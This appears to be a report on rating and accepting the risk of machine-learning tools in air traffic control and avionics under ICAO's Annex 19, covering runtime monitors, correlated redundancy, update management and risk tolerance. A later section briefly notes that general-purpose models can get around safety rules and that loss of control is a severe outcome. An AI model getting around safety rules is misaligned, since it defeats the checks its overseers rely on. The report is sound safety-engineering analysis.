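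Some of the tree's inputs are guesses, so "one in 35 years" looks more certain than it is. Krisper recommends entering ranges instead of single values and having a computer draw many random values from them. If controllers accept anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent of wrong suggestions, the last row ranges from one loss in 35 years to one in 3.5 years.

**A matrix with an evidence mark** keeps ICAO's index and adds a letter to show how well the team knows the likelihood. ICAO does not define this mark, but an organisation could define one like this.

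| Mark | Basis for the likelihood |
|---|---|
| s, strong | A service record, or enough independent trials in realistic conditions to support the level |
| m, moderate | Simulation, shadow operation or other users' records |
| w, weak | Judgement, or a calculation in which one important step is a judgement |

The loss of separation would be rated 3C-w, because the share of errors that controllers accept is a judgement. The organisation then needs a rule for what a weak mark changes. It might treat the risk as one likelihood level higher when deciding tolerability. That would leave 3C yellow but turn 1B, 1C, 2D and 3E from green to yellow, and 2A, 3B and 4C from yellow to red.

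The team should record the penalty for poor evidence as a separate mark in the register, so that they can remove it when better evidence arrives without changing the original estimate. If they raised the likelihood number instead, a later reader could not tell whether a 4 meant that the outcome was more common or that the evidence was poor.

A team that wants a green cell will also want a strong mark, and may manipulate both. The mark is harder to manipulate if it depends on facts an inspector can check, such as the number of independent trials and the season and sector the traffic came from.

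## Residual risk: mitigations, monitoring and model updates

Under ICAO's guide, a team that has rated a risk as 3C can lower the residual risk by reducing the likelihood, the severity, or both.

### No credit for plans

ICAO's rule that a mitigation gets no credit until it is complete also applies to training for the conflict tool. If 58 of an air traffic service's 60 controllers have learned to recognise the tool's typical errors, the service still cannot lower the likelihood rating. It can get credit sooner by switching the tool off wherever an untrained controller is working, because that restriction is complete the day it takes effect.

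A plan to retrain the model deserves even less credit than a planned course with known content, because the retrained model's error rate is unknown until it is tested. The mitigation is complete only when the service has tested the new version, installed it at every working position and removed the old one. Until then, the register should show the rating of the version in use.

Completing a mitigation doesn't prove that it works. ICAO reports that inspectors often find risks rated lower after mitigation with poor justification or none. For example, every controller could attend a training course and still accept as much wrong advice from the model as before.

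### Which rating each mitigation moves

| Mitigation | What it can lower | Evidence that would justify the lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Using the component only in a restricted domain | Likelihood | Tests inside the domain, and a working means of enforcing its limits |
| A detector for unfamiliar inputs | Likelihood | The shares of wrong and right outputs that it blocks on new data |
| A conventional back-up or a second channel | Likelihood | A measurement of how often both fail together |
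| Limits on what the output may trigger | Mainly severity | An analysis of the worst output that the limits still allow |
| Cross-checking by a person | Likelihood | The share of wrong outputs that staff catch in realistic work |

Only limits on the output reliably reduce the severity of harm. For example, a version of the no-entry sign detector that can apply the brakes might sometimes stop the aircraft for a sign that isn't there. Full braking could throw a standing cabin attendant to the floor and injure them, which rates C. Half the braking force might cause only a jolt, which rates D. The aircraft would then need about 40 metres to stop instead of 20, but this is acceptable because automatic braking saves the 46 metres it would cover while a pilot reacted.

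A restricted domain lowers the likelihood only if something keeps the component from operating outside it. A written instruction to switch the conflict tool off above 25 aircraft depends on a controller remembering it when traffic is heaviest. Software can count the aircraft instead, but some limits are harder to check automatically.

### What runtime monitors have achieved

A runtime monitor is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs during use and rejects any that appear unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three kinds on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. The second compared each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training pictures. The third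 checked for patterns inside the network that differed from those present when it detects runways correctly.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
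| Domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal patterns | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the wrong images, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do it. This left 10.5 per cent of images wrong and accepted, only slightly below the 12.0 per cent that rejecting the same number at random would have left. A pilot can therefore trust an accepted result little more than before, so the catch rate alone is not a good reason to lower the likelihood.

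The picture monitor did much better on some deliberately degraded images than on others. With moderate defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42 per cent of images and the monitor rejected every image, right or wrong. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. A service can therefore claim credit for a monitor only under the conditions in which someone has measured its performance. The domain required clear daylight, but the domain monitor could not check for it because the data included no weather information.

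The researchers judged the monitors unsuitable for safety-critical systems because they rejected too many good images. The residual risk also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the crew then lands by hand, the team has to rate the risk of a landing in which the crew loses the aid at short notice.

Geometry can provide a more selective check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. A network locates the four corners of a runway in the image and estimates how uncertain each location is. The software then finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures the mismatch. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position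 and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the mismatch is too large for the estimated uncertainties, the software rejects the result.

The researchers, from Stanford University and Airbus, simulated a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The mismatch clearly separated these cases from normal ones, which is strong evidence that the check detects this one kind of fault. The check gets weaker as the errors at the corners become more alike, and it fails completely if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network locked on to a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners would fit together perfectly, but the calculated position would be wrong.

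### Why two models do not multiply

When a single learned component performs a function alone, it has to meet the function's whole safety requirement, as *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out. An obvious remedy is to add a second model. If each is wrong once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in a million times. In general, the probability is

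P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two models always fail together. For two models that are each wrong once in 1,000 times, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.03 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 3,300 |
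| 0.6 | about 1 in 1,700 |

Even a correlation too small to notice in most tests removes nearly all of the expected benefit. The conflict tool shows how one arises. It is wrong in one ordinary case in 2,000, one thunderstorm diversion in 100 and half of all emergency descents. If a second tool has the same error rates, and the two err independently within each kind of traffic, multiplying their average error rates predicts that both will be wrong at once about once in eight years. Calculating the joint error rate for each kind of traffic and adding the three gives about one joint error every three months, roughly 29 times as many, mostly during emergency descents. The correlation in this example is only about 0.03.

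Measured correlations can be much higher. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on simple image sets and varied the training data, design and starting values. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. Special training brought the average correlation down to zero, but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, but not as well as full independence would. These were small academic tasks, so the 0.60 figure shows that strong correlation is possible but is not suitable for an aviation fault tree. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), the measured correlation between steps was 0.298. For steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time, that would make joint failures 6.7 times as common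 as independence predicts.

Buying components from two suppliers may not reduce risk much if both used the same public data or similar algorithms. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found strongly correlated errors between models of the same family, such as two convolutional networks trained on the same images. Models of different families were often only weakly correlated. Correlations were more widespread among language models, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared basic design. They used small training samples and did not try to maximise accuracy, so the pattern is more useful than the exact values.

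Redundancy can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that several versions of a program can usefully improve reliability even when they are not independent. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives limits that hold however the outputs are combined. The probability that the system is right is at most the probability that at least one model is right, because no vote can recover an answer that every model missed. It is at least the probability that all the models are right at the same time.

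If the service withholds a conflict prediction whenever the two models disagree, undetected errors fall from ten a month to about one every three months, but the service also withholds about 20 predictions a month. To claim this improvement, the service has to run both models on the same traffic, including enough emergency descents, and count how often both are wrong at once, because testing each model separately won't reveal these joint errors.

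### Replacing guesses with measurements

Most likelihood ratings for a new tool contain at least one guess, and monitoring in service can replace some of these guesses with data. The amended Annex 19 requires organisations to measure their safety performance and validate the effectiveness of their risk controls. They do this partly with safety performance indicators, such as the number of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings. When an indicator reaches a value called the alert level, the organisation reopens the assessment.

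For the conflict tool, a useful set of indicators would follow the assumptions behind the rating.

| Indicator | Assumed value | Possible alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 10 a month | 20 in a month |
| Wrong suggestions that controllers accept | About 1 a year | 5 in a year |
| Diversions around thunderstorms | 500 a month | 1,000 in a month |
| Losses of separation involving the tool | 1 in 8 years | 2 in a year |

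The service can count diversions without judging whether the tool was right, so the count can give an early warning that the traffic has changed. The service should also track how often its monitors reject an input and how much spacing controllers leave between crossing aircraft.

A higher alert level causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real increase. If wrong suggestions occur at random and average ten a month, the count will reach an alert level of 20 by chance about once in 24 years. If the true rate doubles, each month has a 53 per cent chance of reaching 20, so the service will usually detect the change within two months. Lowering the alert level to 16 would raise that monthly chance to 84 per cent, but would also cause a false alarm about every 20 months.

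It takes far less evidence to raise a likelihood rating than to lower one. Suppose the service defines likelihood 3 as between once in three years and once in 30 years, and each level covers rates ten times higher than the level below. Two losses of separation within a year are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate belongs at level 4 or higher. A single control centre would need 90 years without a loss of separation to show, with the same confidence, that the rate belongs at level 2 or lower.

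The service can learn faster from errors that happen more often. It had rated the loss of separation 3C, with a range up to 4C because nobody knew whether controllers accept 1 per cent or 10 per cent of wrong suggestions. Likelihood 3 holds if they accept fewer than about 2.8 per cent. The service could establish that in 11 months if controllers accept none of about 108 wrong suggestions, or in 17 months if they accept one. Lowering the likelihood to 2 would require about 1,080 wrong suggestions with none accepted, which would take nine years. Even then, the calculation relies on the guess that one accepted error in ten leads to a loss of separation.

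These measures help only if someone reviews the results. ICAO says inspectors commonly find that organisations have not reviewed an assessment after events that should have changed it. Its sample register has one column for each risk's indicators and alert levels, and another for the people responsible for the actions.

### When the model changes

These measurements describe one version of the model in one setting. Annex 19 requires the organisation to manage the risks of changes, including retraining the model. A new radar feed is also a change, because the same model may respond differently to smoother tracks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical systems, adds three more kinds of change: new users, new tasks and changes in what the system is allowed to do on its own. It points out that the justification for using a system can become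 invalid without any obvious failure.

Better average performance is not enough to justify an update. A new version of the conflict tool could halve the errors in ordinary traffic but get every emergency descent wrong instead of every second one. Total errors would fall from about 10.2 to 8.4 a month, while errors in the most dangerous traffic would double. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports experiments in which an edit to a model looked local on average but completely changed its behaviour for one subgroup.

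Its proposed remedy is to declare before training which inputs the update should affect, and then measure how often the old and new versions differ on all the others. This suits the conflict tool because the service can replay recorded traffic through both versions without anyone having to know the right answers. The limit on differences must be strict, because the tool is wrong only once in 1,000 times, and its error rate would double if one decision in 1,000 changed for the worse. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 have changed, the service needs about 30,000 independent cases without a difference, which is three months of traffic.

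Some of the old assessment will usually survive retraining.

| Part of the assessment | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and their consequences | Keep, and look for new ones |
| Severity | Keep if the use and the tool's authority are the same |
| How often each kind of traffic occurs | Keep if recent |
| Error rate in each kind of traffic | Test again, except where a comparison shows no change |
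| Runtime monitors and joint errors with a second channel | Test again |
| Share of wrong suggestions that controllers accept | Treat as provisional and measure again in service |

Monitors are easy to overlook when a model is updated. A monitor that detects unusual patterns inside a network was trained on the old version, so it may reject good results from the new one or accept bad ones. The controllers' acceptance rate can also change, because the new version's errors may look more convincing.

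Aviation already classifies changes to aircraft as minor or major. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes minor changes as those with no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, strength, reliability or operational characteristics, and suggests a similar division for AI models. The amount of retraining is a poor guide to whether an update to a trained model is minor, so the service has to look at how the model's behaviour changed.

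Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) would require recertification if accuracy fell below a set level or the data distribution changed by more than 30 per cent. If thunderstorm diversions rose from 5 to 20 per cent of the conflict tool's traffic, the distribution would have changed by only 15 per cent, by a simple count of the traffic that changed category. The tool's errors would still rise from about 10 to 25 a month.

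A supplier may also update a model without telling anyone. The contract should forbid this, but the service can also check by replaying the same recorded traffic every night. Since the model is static, an unexplained difference in the output means that something in the software or the computer running it has changed. The recording bypasses the live radar feed, so the service also needs to compare incoming data with earlier data to detect changes in the feed.

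Frequent updates can also prevent a rating from ever being based on service experience. One regulator raised a concern with Hayes and Skogstad that new versions would arrive before anyone had time to assess the old one in real life. If the conflict tool's supplier issues a new version every six months, each version makes about 60 wrong suggestions before it is replaced, but confirming even likelihood 3 takes 108. The service could accept fewer updates, pool its results with those of other users of the same version, or carry evidence forward from one version to the next for traffic in which it has shown that they behave alike.

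## Acceptable risk: by whose standard and on what grounds

Years of monitoring can show that a risk belongs in cell 3C, but someone still has to decide whether an air traffic service should accept a loss of separation every eight years in exchange for the conflict tool's benefits. ICAO's method is much clearer about who makes that decision than about what grounds they should use.

### Acceptable and tolerable

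An organisation only has to monitor an acceptable risk, but it allows a tolerable one only while certain conditions hold. For example, the service might tolerate the conflict tool's 3C risk for six months, in sectors with no more than 25 aircraft, provided that someone counts the tool's wrong suggestions every month.

ICAO notes that some organisations may decide never to leave a residual risk in the yellow zone. This rule doesn't work with ICAO's own example matrix, because a catastrophic outcome has no green cell. The service could follow the rule strictly only by closing, since the possible collision, and every other way its work could contribute to a collision, would stay at 1A whatever precautions it took.

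### As low as reasonably practicable

For a risk that stays yellow after mitigation, the test is whether it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It reflects the view that nobody can remove all risk and that industry and the public will pay only so much to reduce it. Under the usual rule, given in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an organisation keeps adding mitigations until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would gain. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the organisation stop earlier, once the cost exceeds the benefit.

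Suppose the service is considering the conventional rechecking program, which would cut losses of separation from one every eight years to one every 35. Over ten years it would prevent about one. The service puts the cost of a loss of separation at €150,000, of which €40,000 is for investigation and disruption. The other €110,000 is the expected cost of a collision, based on a one-in-10,000 chance of losing €1.1 billion in lives and aircraft. The program's benefit over ten years is therefore about €145,000.

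If the program costs €300,000, twice its benefit, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. To decline it under ALARP, the service would have to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is hard to argue when lives are at stake. If the program costs €1.5 million, ten times its benefit, the service could probably decline it.

ICAO's 2023 guide recommends a cost-benefit analysis but gives no ratio at which a cost becomes disproportionate. The result also depends heavily on the least certain number in the calculation, the share of losses of separation that end in a collision. If that share is one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, the benefit rises to about €1.1 million, and rejecting the €1.5 million program becomes hard to justify.

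Some industries set numerical limits for the tolerable zone. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The range between these limits corresponds to ICAO's yellow zone, which has no numerical limits unless an organisation sets them.

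### Who may accept a risk

Annex 19 requires each organisation to define which levels of management may decide whether a risk is tolerable. A service might let a unit manager accept a risk rated 3D, require the director of operations to decide on a 3C, and reserve decisions on a 1A for the accountable executive, who answers for the whole safety management system.

These managers apply limits set by top management. ICAO leaves it to the highest level of management to decide which cells of the matrix are red, yellow and green, and asks them to document the choice, review it periodically and keep it consistent with the organisation's safety policy. The guide describes acceptance as "always a business, executive decision".

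The State judges an organisation's safety management system as a whole and does not approve each risk the organisation runs. Under ICAO's amended Annex, an airline must make its system acceptable to the State of the Operator, normally where it has its principal place of business. An air traffic service must satisfy the State responsible for designating it. When the State accepts a system, it accepts the method for rating risks, presumably including the colours of the risk matrix. Under a note in the Annex, the organisation's responsibilities do not pass to the State.

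Amendment 2 strengthens State supervision by requiring States to periodically assess each organisation's safety management system and monitor its safety performance. The old text only recommended a periodic review of performance. How much this adds will depend on the inspectors. In its 2023 guide, ICAO lists too little challenge from safety managers and the authorities' own assessors as a common finding.

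### The end of the "acceptable level of safety performance"

Until Amendment 2, each State also had to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its civil aviation. The Annex didn't require this level to be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, though the phrase suggests one. According to a note, a State could achieve the level by running its safety programme and having indicators and targets that showed it managed safety effectively.

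ICAO removed the requirement because States had trouble establishing such a level. After an international air navigation conference recommended a review, ICAO replaced the requirement with what it calls "more foundational" provisions. States must now establish safety performance indicators, add qualitative means where they need them, and set targets where appropriate. Even this work will take years, partly because meaningful indicators need data that States may not have.

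ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of slides for a regional meeting in Cairo, defines a target as the value of an indicator that a State or organisation plans to reach over a given period. A State that aims for a 10 per cent cut and achieves 4 per cent has missed its target, but nothing in the definitions makes its aviation unacceptable.

ICAO still defines safety as the state in which aviation risks "are reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", but it no longer asks States to establish that level. The amendment also appears to drop a recommendation that States ensure that each organisation's indicators and targets are acceptable to them. Instead, States should ensure that organisations' measurements take account of the national ones.

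The change matters less for a single tool than it might seem, because a national level of safety performance was always too general to determine whether one control centre could use one model. In practice, the standard for the conflict tool is the tolerability matrix that the service has adopted and the State has accepted.

### Grounds for accepting an AI component

A manager with the authority to accept a risk still needs a reason to do so. The simplest reason is that the tool meets an absolute target, a fixed maximum rate at which it may cause harm. Manufacturers already work to such targets, with a maximum probability for each level of severity.

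An acceptable failure rate needs a basis. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, points out that uses such as real-time collision avoidance have neither a social consensus on acceptable failure rates nor an accident record from which to derive one. Air traffic control is in a better position because its services already record losses of separation. A more awkward problem is that a fixed target can exclude a tool that is safer than what the service does now, because the target takes no account of the current risk.

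Comparing the tool with the equipment it replaces avoids that problem. European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"), under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The weakness of this approach is that small declines can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each new version of a model has an error rate 5 per cent higher than the last, a difference too small for tests to detect. After ten versions the error rate is 63 per cent higher, although every comparison came out as "no worse". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar danger among AI developers as a "boiling frog" dynamic. A service can prevent this drift by comparing every new version with the same earlier one.

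The service could instead ask whether the tool is no worse than a competent controller, since the public already trusts controllers with the job. But error rates are comparable only if the errors are similar. Aviation has had decades to adapt to human mistakes. For example, pilots read instructions back because people mishear them. There may be no such protection against mistakes people don't make, so a tool with the same error rate as a controller could still cause more accidents.

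The broadest ground is lower total risk, which lets the service accept new kinds of error as long as total harm falls. Fewer accidents are hard to object to, but the benefits and harms may fall on different people. If a tool prevents errors among airliners in crowded sectors but handles emergency descents badly, it makes most passengers safer while increasing the risk to those already in an emergency. The estimate of total risk also has to include errors that nobody has seen yet, so it is least reliable when the tool is new.

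ALARP can also be a ground for accepting a risk, and it gives developers a reason to keep improving a tool that has met every target. On its own, though, it sets no upper limit on risk, so a dangerous tool passes if every further mitigation is very expensive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. ALARP therefore makes sense only below a maximum level of risk set on other grounds.

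### Ten errors prevented and one introduced

Different grounds for accepting a risk can lead to different conclusions about the same tool, as an invented case shows. Suppose that 20 pairs of aircraft would lose separation each year if controllers worked without any aid. The service's present conventional program prevents six of these losses, leaving 14. A learned tool would prevent ten but cause one of its own, for a total of 11. About once a year, it treats two aircraft with similar call signs as one and suggests a climb through the level of the aircraft it has dropped, and a busy controller passes the instruction on. No controller would mistake two radar blips for one aircraft.

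| Ground | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute target for the whole service | At most 12 losses of separation a year | Accept: there are 11 |
| Absolute target for each tool | At most one loss caused in ten years | Reject: it causes one a year |
| No worse than the old equipment | 11 losses against 14 | Accept |
| No worse than a competent human, by number | 11 losses against 20 | Accept |
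| No worse than a competent human, by kind | No error that a competent controller would not make | Reject |
| Lower total risk | Fewer expected collisions than with the old program | Depends on how dangerous the new error is |
| ALARP | No reasonable mitigation left undone | Reject until the service adds a cheap check |

The same component can pass or fail against either the absolute target or the human comparison, depending on how the service words the test. Choosing between them therefore settles little until someone has written down what to count. A service that decides what to count after seeing the results can choose the answer it wants.

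For total risk, suppose again that one ordinary loss of separation in 10,000 ends in a collision. The service should then expect 14 collisions in 10,000 years with the old program, and ten plus any caused by the new error with the tool. If the new error is no more likely than the others to end in a collision, the total is 11 and the tool is better. If it is four times as likely, the tool and the old program carry equal risk. If it is ten times as likely, the tool is no better than having no aid.

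The new error could well be that dangerous, because the tool has lost track of an aircraft and will give no further warning about it. One case a year is too few for the service to measure the chance of a collision from experience, so it has to judge which other barriers, such as the ground system's conflict alert, would still work.

ALARP is the most practical standard here. A simple conventional program can compare the number of aircraft on the radar with the number the tool is tracking, and block the tool's suggestion when they differ. The check costs very little, so the service has no good reason to use the tool without it.

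Some strange errors have no such cheap remedy. For these, the service can combine grounds for accepting the risk. It could cap losses of separation for the whole service, require the tool to lower total risk compared with the present equipment, and then use ALARP to reduce the remaining risk.

### Risk per flight and risk across a fleet

Any ground for accepting a risk also needs a unit for measuring it, such as events per flight or events per year. Suppose a model that warns crews about unsafe approaches causes a hazardous event (severity B) once in 10 million flights. That rate is the relevant figure for a passenger, and it stays the same however many other aircraft carry the model. An airline with 10,000 flights a week should expect such an event about once in 19 years. If 40 airlines of that size use the model, they should expect about two a year in total.

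On the tenfold likelihood scale used earlier for losses of separation, where 3 means between once in three years and once in 30 years, each airline rates the risk 3B, which is yellow. A regulator who applies the same scale to all 40 airlines together gets 4B, which is red. ICAO's example scales don't specify whose flights to count, so both ratings are correct, even though the airlines may tolerate the risk and the regulator may not.

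When traffic grows, it matters whether a risk limit is set per flight or per year. If traffic doubles and the rate of events per flight stays the same, the number of events doubles. A yearly limit then requires the rate per flight to fall by half, while a per-flight limit lets the total rise. A passenger deciding whether to board has reason to care about the rate, but a State that has to answer for the accidents has reason to care about the total.

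### Developers of general-purpose models

Companies that build general-purpose AI models face the same decision with much less information. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended that these companies use likelihood-severity matrices. They also suggested adding a severity level called "global" above "catastrophic", and giving severity more weight than likelihood when setting priorities. Where nobody can estimate likelihood, a company could instead rate vulnerability, which depends mainly on whether controls exist and how well they work.

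An air traffic service knows what a collision is and roughly how bad it would be, but an AI developer may have to compare deaths with lasting environmental damage, or with misinformation that leaves the public less able to tell what is true. Koessler and Schuett accept that rating the severity of these harms depends on ethical questions, and suggest rating events that could lead to them, such as users getting around a safeguard. They leave open how a company should decide how much risk it is willing to take.

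*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers usually set capability thresholds instead, applying certain protections once a model can do certain things. But harm also depends on who uses the model and what threats exist outside the company, just as the conflict tool's risk depends on what controllers do with its advice.

Many developers also judge "marginal risk", the difference in risk from a baseline. They choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. An air traffic service makes a similar judgement when it compares a tool with the equipment it replaces, but it usually has one obvious baseline.

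Some developers do not explain how they set their limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 0 per cent for its process of defining risk tolerance. The evaluators found no evidence that the provider had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept, or considered the norms of other industries. An airline would do better at consulting regulators, since it needs their acceptance, but Annex 19 doesn't require it to consult passengers.

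### What aviation has and advanced AI lacks

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling for advanced AI with practice in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They describe how, between the late 1990s and the 2010s, aviation moved from fixed design rules towards safety management based on probability estimates. Many fixed rules remain. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that failure is.

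All five fields combine such deterministic requirements with probability estimates. Touzet and colleagues find both underdeveloped in advanced AI. Developers measure what models can do, but they seldom trace every step from a capability to a harm and estimate its likelihood.

Deterministic guarantees are further from being achieved because engineers cannot list every credible accident for a general-purpose system, models can get around safety rules, and nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system. Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, and they want much more research on AI systems that engineers can prove safe.

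These problems are much smaller for the conflict tool, which has one function and a controller between it and the aircraft. The service can also set its own deterministic requirement that controllers be able to keep all traffic apart if the tool fails at the busiest time of day. It can test this by switching the tool off in a simulator, much as a manufacturer demonstrates that a twin-engine aircraft can climb on one engine.

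Touzet and colleagues suggest one possible arrangement in which developers estimate the risk of harm, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a limit fixed in advance. They leave the choice of limit to policymakers and democratic deliberation. This arrangement resembles aircraft certification more than it resembles the use of ICAO's matrix, where the same organisation estimates the risk and sets the limit.

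### Should the organisation that pays set the tolerance?

There are good reasons to let an organisation set its own standard for acceptable risk. ICAO points out that aerial photography does not carry the same risk as flying passengers, so a single standard could be too strict for one and too lax for the other. The organisation also knows its operation better than the State does, and an accident could ruin the organisation. ICAO mentions cost and reputation as reasons a company might refuse a risk rated 3B. Incheon airport includes financial losses and airport closures in its severity scale, and ICAO reports that ground handlers there have become more careful. States also had trouble with an acceptable level of safety performance, which suggests that they would not easily set a better standard.

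But the organisation's interests differ from those of its passengers. It pays for every mitigation, but it pays for an accident only if one happens. One sample severity scale in ICAO's guide puts the loss of more than 30 per cent of the annual budget on the same level as multiple deaths. A company that adopts this scale has in effect put a price on lives, and the price is lower for a small company because its budget is smaller. Inspectors already find users who adjust definitions to reach a green cell, and users have more room to do so when a model is new and there is little evidence about it.

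In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, which covers general-purpose AI, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the technical and moral judgements involved in accepting a risk. They argue that the developer's safety engineers or managers should not make the moral judgement alone, and that it should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable. In mature fields, engineers may be able to look up a threshold in a standard that the legislator has approved. *Bounding the Black Box* similarly argues against leaving acceptable failure rates to engineers or self-certification.

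The same distinction applies in a control room. The service is best placed to estimate how often controllers accept a wrong suggestion, but it has no special authority to decide how many losses of separation the public should tolerate. The State can already influence that decision when it judges the service's safety management system. An authority could reject a matrix that doesn't define the boundary of its red region in numbers, and agree those numbers with the service before anyone rates the tool. The service could still set a stricter limit for itself and choose its own mitigations.
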